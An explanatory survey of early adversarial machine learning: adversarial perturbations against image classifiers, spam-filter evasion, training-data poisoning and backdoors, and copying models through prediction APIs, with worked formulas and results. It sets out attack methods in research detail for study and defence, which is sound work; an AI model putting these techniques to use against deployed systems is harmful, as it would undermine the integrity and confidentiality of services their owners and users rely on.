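# Adversarial examples, model extraction and backdoors: the early security failures of deep learning

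## How image classifiers are trained, tested and attacked

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "stop sign" or "dog". Since 2012 the leading image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled pictures rather than by a programmer's rules. Between 2013 and 2017 researchers showed three ways to attack such classifiers, even those with excellent test scores. An attacker can alter a picture very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, copy the classifier by collecting its answers, or tamper with its training so that it gives a wrong label whenever a chosen pattern appears. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them.

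### From pixels to confidence scores

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three values per pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of layer *i* as

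a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

A layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights *w*, adds constants *b*, and applies a non-linear function φ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without φ, the layers together would amount to a single linear formula.

The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "car" become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities are called confidence scores, and the class with the highest one is the label. However, the formula does not guarantee that labels with a confidence score of 0.67 are right two times in three.

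Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss for the picture above is 0.41 if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a car. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of labelled pictures, works out the loss, calculates the gradient backwards through the layers (backpropagation) and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of steps produce a trained classifier, or model. Its weights are rarely the best possible. Gu and colleagues note that finding the true minimum is computationally intractable in general, so training relies on methods that tend to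 work but are not guaranteed to.

An attacker can use the same slope calculation as training, but hold the weights fixed and take the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. They show which small changes in brightness would increase the loss most. Most attacks on trained classifiers in this literature start from these slopes.

### What a test score assumes

Engineers keep some labelled pictures out of training and use them as a test set. A model's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered pictures that it labels correctly. Most test scores in this field come from three collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, including ships, cats and trucks. The most commonly used version of ImageNet holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

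A test on 10,000 pictures measures clean accuracy precisely. At a score of 99%, the sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point. But this assumes, as *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains, that the training pictures, the test pictures and the pictures the model will classify in use are all drawn independently from the same source. If the source changes, because of a new camera or a different country's road signs, the old score may no longer apply. This change is called a distribution shift. An attacker, instead of drawing pictures at random from the source, searches for ones the model gets wrong, and these can be so rare that 10,000 random draws would not include any.

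In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes to a picture too small to see often change a network's answer substantially. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Before then, researchers had also expected, mostly without saying so, that a network that recognises cats well would give nearly the same answer before and after such a change, since the picture still shows a cat.

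### How large is a small change?

The change added to a picture to make an adversarial example is the perturbation, and its size can mean several things. Serban and colleagues list the three usual measures:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers: square every difference, add them up, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

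The choice of measure matters because two changes can be almost the same size on one measure and very different on another. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same L2 size, 1.73, but the maximum L∞ size of 1. The first change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, and the second like a bright dot. A defence that works against one may not work against the other, so researchers who claim robustness have to state which measure they used. The three measures also don't match human eyesight very well. Sliding a detailed picture sideways by one pixel is a huge change on all of them, but a person would hardly notice it. Serban and colleagues treat the right measure as an open question.

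Most tests fix a perturbation budget (ε), the largest change the attacker may make. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is common. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack within the budget. Researchers disagreed early on about what an attack should aim for. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which suits a study of how sensitive networks are. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, argue that this goal doesn't suit security tests, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works and will use the whole budget to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. They recommend plotting accuracy as the budget grows. This can reverse a ranking of models, because the accuracy of the model that does better on clean pictures may collapse first.

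### Three points of attack

*Before training*, the attacker can add or alter training examples, which is called data poisoning. She may want to cause as many errors as possible, enough to make the system useless, which security researchers call a loss of availability. Or she may want to cause a few particular errors while everything else keeps working, which is a loss of integrity because the system's answers can no longer be trusted. A backdoor is a loss of integrity in which behaviour planted during training appears only when a trigger, such as a certain sticker, is in the picture. The attacker's control over training varies widely. Someone who contributes pictures to a public collection controls a few examples, while a contractor who trains the whole model for a customer, the case that Gu and colleagues examined, controls everything except the customer's final accuracy check. Her knowledge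 also varies, from the full training set and method to a reasonable guess at both.

*Once the model is in use*, the attacker can change only the inputs. She wants either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), and the result is again a loss of integrity. With white-box access she knows the weights and can calculate gradients. With black-box access she sees only the model's outputs for inputs she chooses, sometimes with confidence scores and sometimes just the label. Biggio and Roli fairly object to describing the black-box attacker as having no knowledge. She knows what the classifier is for, so she has a good idea of the training data, and with images she knows that the inputs are pixels. That is often enough to train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one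 model to fool another.

An attacker can attempt model extraction through the *query interface* (API), the channel by which customers send pictures to a hosted model and get answers back. She tries to build a copy of the model from its answers, without altering the model or anyone else's inputs. The owner loses the confidentiality of a model that was expensive to make. Because the copy is a white box, its holder can also work out adversarial examples on it at leisure and then try them on the original.

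### Spam filters and the years before deep learning

All of these attacks predate their well-known use against deep networks. The early targets were mostly spam filters, which spammers tried to evade from the start.

Many spam filters of the early 2000s weighted each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in ordinary mail, then added up the weights. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) simulated a spammer who knew the weights and could add up to 20 innocent words to a message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the words were added and all 481 afterwards. A filter redesigned to expect this spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, but the redesign assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods. When the researchers let the two sides keep adapting to each other, they never reached a stable outcome. The same year,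 the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how someone might attack a filter without knowing its weights. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added, and trained a second filter on the copies that got through.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) developed a theory of how an attacker can learn about a spam filter by querying it. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the first into the second a word at a time. When the filter's decision changes, the last word changed must affect its score, and further queries can measure the weights of other words. For filters that add up weighted, continuously varying features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can estimate every weight as closely as desired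 with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are simply present or absent, finding out even whether a given feature matters can be intractable, but the attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. An attacker can therefore evade a filter without reproducing it accurately, a result that *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended to a broader family of classifiers.

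Lowd and Meek also tried their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, a typical successful run took about 10,000 queries and ended with 12 word changes against one filter, and took about 25,000 queries and 34 changes against the other. In 16% and 28% of runs, depending on the filter, the attack never found a first word to start from. Ten thousand is a lot of test messages to send, but Lowd and Meek had designed their method to make proofs easy and expected a practical attacker to need far fewer.

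The next attacks poisoned the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that its users retrain on incoming mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts blocking legitimate mail. A small percentage of such messages in the training set did serious damage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1, and used gradients to alter one mislabelled training picture so that it would do the most harm. In the runs they showed, that picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set had only 100 pictures, and the attacker knew all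 of them, so the result is weak evidence of what one bad picture would do among a million.

Making a classifier more complex does not by itself protect it from evasion, though some researchers thought for a while that it might. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their strongest evasion attempt against a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the non-linearity was protecting it. Biggio and Roli explain that the attempt failed because it was suited to linear classifiers and too crude for any others. Šrndić and Laskov then joined Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, which used attacks that followed the gradient of the target classifier. Malicious PDFs evaded linear detectors almost every time after 5 to 10 keywords were added.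 An attacker who had only a substitute classifier trained on 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the detector.

Small neural networks seemed robust only because the attack's gradient search stalled at the start. Their output was so flat over most of the input space that the gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made each file more like legitimate ones, the search could continue and the networks failed too.

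The setting and the scale of the effect were new with deep learning. Spam and malware detectors exist to stop an opponent, so nobody was surprised when opponents tried to evade them. Szegedy and colleagues were studying what networks learn about ordinary photographs and had no opponent in mind.

### What different studies can establish

Nearly all of these results came from simulations, and laboratory experiments still make up most of the evidence about image classifiers. An experiment can show that an attack works with a certain kind of access and budget, and varying one factor at a time can help explain why. It cannot show that anyone will use the attack in practice. Threat models describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do, but Serban and colleagues point out that this attacker is hypothetical and may not resemble anyone in the real world.

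One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence is robust, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor, as happened with the flat neural networks. Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as putting an upper bound on the harm an attacker could do. That holds only if the test attack is about as good as any attack can be, so it is important to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

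A proof can rule out every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, or show that an attack must succeed. It applies only within its definitions, so a guarantee for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value does not cover a sticker. Field tests on commercial services and printed objects include conditions that laboratory tests leave out, such as cameras, lighting and unknown processing steps, but each describes one system at one date. The only evidence of what attackers actually do comes from records of misuse and surveys of the people who run these systems, and both miss attacks that nobody noticed or that companies preferred not to report.

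## Laboratory experiments on perturbed images

### The search for the smallest change

In their search for the smallest perturbation that changes a label, Szegedy and colleagues started from a picture *x* that a network labelled correctly and chose a wrong label *l*. They wanted the perturbation *r* that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here *f* is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

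c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives the altered picture the chosen label, so minimizing the second term moves the picture towards that label, while minimizing the first keeps it close to the original. The researchers adjusted the constant *c* until they found a small change that worked. The search can miss the smallest such change, so the sizes they reported are upper limits on it.

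The method succeeded on every picture and network tested. The best-known results came from AlexNet, which won the main ImageNet competition in 2012. The researchers randomly picked photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, and after the changes it labelled them all "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the typical change per colour value (the root mean square) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

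Experiments on MNIST measured how large the changes had to be to bring accuracy down to 0%. For a network with two hidden layers that misread only 1.5% of unaltered test digits, a typical change of about 0.065 per pixel was enough. Random noise of size 1, about fifteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, although a person could hardly read the digits. Noise of size 0.1, which is a fairer comparison, caused no errors on the network's own training digits. A linear classifier with no hidden layers also reached 0% accuracy after changes of almost the same size, 0.062, so depth was not the cause.

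### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such finely tuned perturbations depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Two had identical layer sizes but learned from different halves, and the third had different layer sizes. They then altered test digits to fool one network and ran them through the other two.

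| Change to the test digits | Error of the attacked network | Error of a network with other layer sizes, same training digits | Error of a network with the same layer sizes, other training digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, smallest that works (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

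The smallest perturbations transferred only weakly to a network trained on separate data, causing 5.9% errors, compared with 2.4% for noise. This is not surprising, because a perturbation just large enough to fool one network may be too small to fool another. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations in the same direction, transfer became much stronger, with error rates ranging from 22% to 98% across all pairings of these three networks.

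Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained adversarial examples by suggesting that they might occupy tiny "pockets" in the space of possible pictures, so rare that a test set never contains one, yet spread so densely that one lies beside almost every picture. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the comparison with a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every fraction wrong. A number picked at random is practically certain not to be a fraction, so the rule gets a perfect test score, even though there are fractions as near as you like to any number. Tanay and Griffin point out that nobody had explained why training would produce such a peculiar rule, though Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the many non-linear steps in a deep network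 made it possible.

### The linear account

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite: that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear classifier, which adds up weighted input values as the early spam filters did. If *w* is the list of weights and *η* the perturbation, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

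If no value may change by more than ε, adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative raises the score the most. This perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). With *n* values and an average weight size of *m*, the score rises by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 0.007, less than two brightness steps, each change moves the score by 0.00007. If all the changes push the score the same way, the total is 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If they are the same size but have random signs, most of them cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, to about 388 × 0.00007, or 0.03. If the other classes' scores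 stay the same, a rise of 10.5 multiplies the class's odds under the softmax formula by about 36,000, while a rise of 0.03 increases them by 3%.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs come close, because near-linear networks are easier to train. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for instance, leaves positive ones exactly as they were. If a network is roughly linear around a given picture, then the slopes of its loss can stand in for the weights, and the perturbation becomes

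η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

*J* is the loss, θ the network's weights, *y* the correct label, and ∇ₓ the list of slopes with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas the earlier search needed many. It applies the full allowed change in one step and does not look for the smallest change.

*Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) reproduces a demonstration in which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google, labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change equal to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the network labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

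The measurements on whole test sets used a much larger budget. On MNIST it was 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A change that large is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a person can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. The error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A similar network for CIFAR-10 had 87.15% error at 96.6% confidence. An operator could not catch such confident mistakes by discarding uncertain answers.

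Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether plenty of practice with noise would help. They trained one maxout network on digits in which every pixel had randomly gone up or down by the full budget, and another on digits with random changes of any size within it. On adversarial examples the two networks had 86.2% and 90.4% error, hardly different from the 89.4% of the network that saw no noise in training. The linear account predicts this failure. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a network that sees only noise in training almost never meets an aligned perturbation. (Training on adversarial examples themselves, known as adversarial training, did help.)

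Radial basis function networks, which are less linear and respond strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points, also behaved as the account predicts. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, it was too simple to be a very good classifier, and the researchers could not train deeper versions to a low error rate.

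### Taking many small steps

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step based on slopes calculated at the original picture, so it can end up in the wrong place if the slopes change along the way. Iterative attacks take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared both approaches against a search method of their own. The table gives their results for attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations on a scale from 0 to 1.

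| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |
| Many steps (iterative gradient sign) | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| Carlini and Wagner's search | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |

Taking many steps mattered most when the attack had to produce a chosen label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When any wrong label counted as success, all three attacks fooled the ImageNet network every time, with an average change of 0.004, or about one brightness step. In the most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a difference nobody could see.

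Carlini and Wagner went back to the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues but replaced the loss with the gap between the raw scores of the chosen class and its strongest rival. The softmax formula flattens the usual loss when the network is confident. They found that the average slope of this loss was about half a million times smaller at the original picture than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of the weight *c* suited the whole search. Raw scores change much more steadily. Their perturbations were two to ten times smaller than the best published ones, measured by L2 size or by the number of pixels altered.

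Carlini and Wagner's better attacks could make a network read an all-black picture as any digit. They needed much smaller changes than earlier researchers had made, and none of the altered pictures looked like a digit. The earlier results had suggested that the network needed to see something digit-like, because a person could recognise some of them, including the 0 and the 2.

An iterative attack can stall where no small step increases the network's loss, even though a better attack exists elsewhere. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, takes repeated steps that increase the loss, and pulls the picture back whenever it exceeds the budget. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of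 several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and none stood out as far worse for the network, so an attacker doesn't need a lucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their runs could have missed an isolated, much more harmful point.

### One perturbation for most pictures

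All these attacks calculate a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation that works on most pictures. Their method goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a photograph's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the total to fit a size limit.

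The researchers calculated each universal perturbation from 10,000 photographs and let it change each colour value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. On 50,000 photographs not used in the calculation, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on which of six ImageNet networks they attacked. These figures count every changed label, including any that were wrong to begin with, so they are not quite error rates. In a separate comparison on one network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random perturbations of the same L2 size changed 10%. Using more photographs made the perturbations more effective, but 500, fewer than one per class, were enough to change over 30% of labels on GoogLeNet.

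These perturbations also transferred to networks they were not made for. One made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five networks, while one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. Transfer was highest between networks with closely related designs.

To find out why one perturbation works on so many pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible pictures where a classifier's label switches from one class to another. For each photograph, they found the shortest route to the boundary. A relatively small set of directions accounted for most of these routes. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important directions changed 38% of labels, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise of the same size. The weakness is therefore partly a property of the network as a whole, and an attacker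 who has found it on some pictures can use it on others.

### Rare pockets or broad regions

The pockets account explains quite well why test scores are high, why random noise does little harm, and why there is an adversarial example near every picture. It explains transfer less well, because two networks trained on different data would have to develop the same tiny pockets. It also does not explain why one rough step, or one fixed perturbation, lands in a pocket so often.

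The linear account explains these facts more easily. Any perturbation that lines up well enough with the slopes will raise the loss, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues gradually enlarged a perturbation and found that the raw scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of sizes. Carlini and Wagner moved from an original picture to its adversarial version and found that the chosen class's raw score also rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used straight-line extrapolation to predict how large a perturbation each MNIST test digit could take before its label changed. The predictions were accurate for digits whose labels a small change could flip and less accurate for the others.

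In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave more direct evidence by counting dimensions. They looked for perturbations of one picture that were all at right angles to each other. On a simple MNIST network they found 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Mixing the perturbations at random nearly always produced another adversarial example. The counts depend on the network and on the size of perturbation allowed, which here was roughly three times the smallest that works. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type that researchers normally use for images, the averages were 15 and 2.

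In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough version on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test pictures, they found 50 directions at right angles to each other in which the boundary was close, then measured the distance to it along random directions in between. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and they concluded that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets. Fifty is still a small share of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, which helps to explain why noise is so ineffective. Noise spreads over all 3,072, so typically only about 13% of its length lies in a given 50-dimensional space.

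Transfer has a similar geometric explanation. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far MNIST digits were from the boundaries of two neural networks in an adversarial direction. The average distance to the first boundary was 1.64, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart, so a perturbation that goes a little past the first usually crosses the second as well. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that the boundaries are close because networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this by checking whether different models made the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network. This supports the idea, though Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that it doesn't explain every shared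 mistake.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which there was no transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both were vulnerable.

Tanay and Griffin made the most detailed case against the linear account. They mainly objected that adding pixels to a picture increases both the perturbation's effect on the score and the score itself, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling each classifier on 99% of digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger pictures had over 50 times as many pixels. The calculation with 150,528 values is therefore incomplete. Its total of 10.5 is correct, but that changes the label only if the gap between the scores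 is smaller than 10.5, and the calculation doesn't include that gap.

They also showed that linear classifiers can be free of adversarial examples. Suppose the left half of every picture is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, and the only way to fool it is to repaint the right half, which a person would notice.

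In their own account, real pictures occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel combinations. A decision boundary can cut this sheet in the right place but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because test pictures all lie on the sheet, but a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Such tilting should depend on features that hardly vary among real pictures. Serban and colleagues report that later researchers removed these features and gained very little robustness, which counts against at least the simplest version of the idea.

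Other results also suggest that linearity is only a partial explanation. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the slope at the original picture, and the match with the slope got worse as larger perturbations were allowed. Cubuk and colleagues attribute the errors to near ties: for many pictures the two highest raw scores are nearly equal, so a small push reverses their order. They saw errors grow with perturbation size in much the same way in linear models, deep ImageNet networks and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. Serban and colleagues conclude that no explanation is generally accepted, including the proposal that perturbations exploit patterns that really do help to predict labels. Still, the evidence for broad regions is now much stronger than the evidence for pockets, and near a picture the linear approximation usually works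 well enough to find an attack. It is less successful at predicting which classifiers will be vulnerable or how large the perturbation must be.

### Limits of digital white-box tests

Most of these experiments assumed white-box access and exact control over every pixel. Carlini and Wagner call full access a realistic assumption, since an attacker can train a substitute model and rely on transfer. But the transfer rates above range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and they were measured on networks that researchers had trained on public datasets. An attacker facing a company's hosted model may not know what data the model was trained on or how images are processed before they reach it. Serban and colleagues consider black-box tests much more relevant to such attackers.

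Exact control is also a strong assumption. Cubuk and colleagues found that a budget of 0.2 brightness steps lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet network they tested by 10 to 25 percentage points. This result is informative about the networks, but an ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so it could not hold such an image. An attacker who has to work through a camera faces greater obstacles. Zhang and Li note that shifting or rotating an adversarial example, or changing the lighting, often restores the correct label.

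The tests do not show that an attacker would want an invisible change. Researchers limit the perturbation to make sure the correct label hasn't changed. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter may not care whether it looks altered, and may have simpler options, such as cropping it. Serban and colleagues describe a dispute over this, in which some researchers claim security consequences and others ask them to specify the attacker and the system first.

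Finding an adversarial example near every test image does not show how often a network will encounter one when nobody is attacking it. Szegedy and colleagues said in 2013 that they did not know how often such inputs appear. Random noise generally leaves labels unchanged, which suggests that adversarial examples are rare among accidental changes of the same size. But blur, fog and worn-out cameras don't produce random noise, and measuring their effect takes different experiments.

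## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

Lowd and Meek's method for estimating a spam filter's weights used only yes-or-no answers. By 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML were selling services that trained a model on a customer's data and then used it to answer queries. The answers included confidence scores as well as labels. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how much an attacker could learn about a model from those scores.

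### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that these services offered. It is a linear classifier for two classes that takes the weighted sum of *d* input values, plus a constant β (the bias), and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

An attacker can undo the conversion by computing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives her one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. She can find all d + 1 unknowns with d + 1 queries, provided that no equation follows from the others.

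Copying a logistic regression model with two inputs takes three queries. Suppose the model answers 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.119 at (0, 1). The log-odds are −1, 1 and −2. At (0, 0) the weights are multiplied by zero, so the bias is −1. Raising the first input to 1 moves the log-odds from −1 to 1, so the first weight is 2. Raising the second input instead moves them from −1 to −2, so the second weight is −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any other query. At (1, 1) the log-odds are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

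The number of queries needed depends on the number of input features, not on the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a hundred. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested.

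Models with more than two classes or a hidden layer produce non-linear equations, which the attacker can solve approximately with the methods used to train models. A neural network with 20 hidden units had 2,225 unknowns. The copy agreed with it on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

Decision trees needed a different approach because they have no smooth formula to solve. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a value is above 40, and gives the same label and score to every input that reaches the same endpoint, or leaf. The score therefore roughly identifies the leaf. The researchers changed one input value at a time and narrowed down the threshold at which the score changed. This method could miss the split between two leaves with the same label and score. BigML's service also accepted queries with some values left blank, which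 revealed the tree's tests one at a time from the top. On a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, using blank values raised the copy's agreement with the original on test data from 92% to 100%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested their attacks online:

| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
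| Amazon, logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their originals on every input tested, and Amazon charged seven cents for the digit queries. The researchers had trained the originals in their own accounts, so the tests show what the services' answers revealed but are not evidence that anyone had copied another customer's model. The models were also tiny by image-recognition standards. The digit model sorted 64-pixel images into ten classes, which makes 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknowns, and the researchers used one query for each.

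Copying a model took more queries when the confidence scores were hidden, but it was still possible. For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Copying logistic regressions with several classes to more than 99.9% agreement took about 26,000 queries instead of 260. Copying small neural networks to about 99% agreement took 108,200 queries. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether an attacker who needed that many queries would save any money compared with paying for the service.

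### Training a copy on the answers

A deep image classifier has millions of weights, far too many to recover by these methods. An attacker can instead collect pictures, have the hosted model label them, and train her own network on the labeled pictures. In 2026, AI companies accused others of copying their language models in the same way.

How well a model can be copied through its answers depends on what the attacker wants from the copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct label, and fidelity is how often it gives the same label as the original. Suppose the original labels 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%, while one that matches the original on every picture, including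 its ten mistakes, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Functional equivalence, the hardest goal, requires the same output for every possible input, including meaningless ones. A thief who wants to offer a competing service needs accuracy, while an attacker who wants to study the original's weaknesses, for instance to make adversarial examples that transfer to it, needs fidelity.

In 2019 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz introduced an attack called Knockoff Nets, which assumes that the attacker knows very little. She doesn't know the original's design, its training data or even what its labels mean. She sends it a large number of everyday photographs, collects the full list of confidence scores for each, and uses them to adjust a network that someone else has already trained on ImageNet. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*,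 repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs against five classifiers of their own:

| What the original classifies | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 species of bird | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina scans, 5 grades | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| 43 German traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

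The copy learned to classify traffic signs from photographs of other things. Such photographs were still informative because the original has to divide its confidence among 43 signs whatever picture it receives, and the way it does so reveals something about which shapes and colours it responds to. The copy of the retina model was much less successful.

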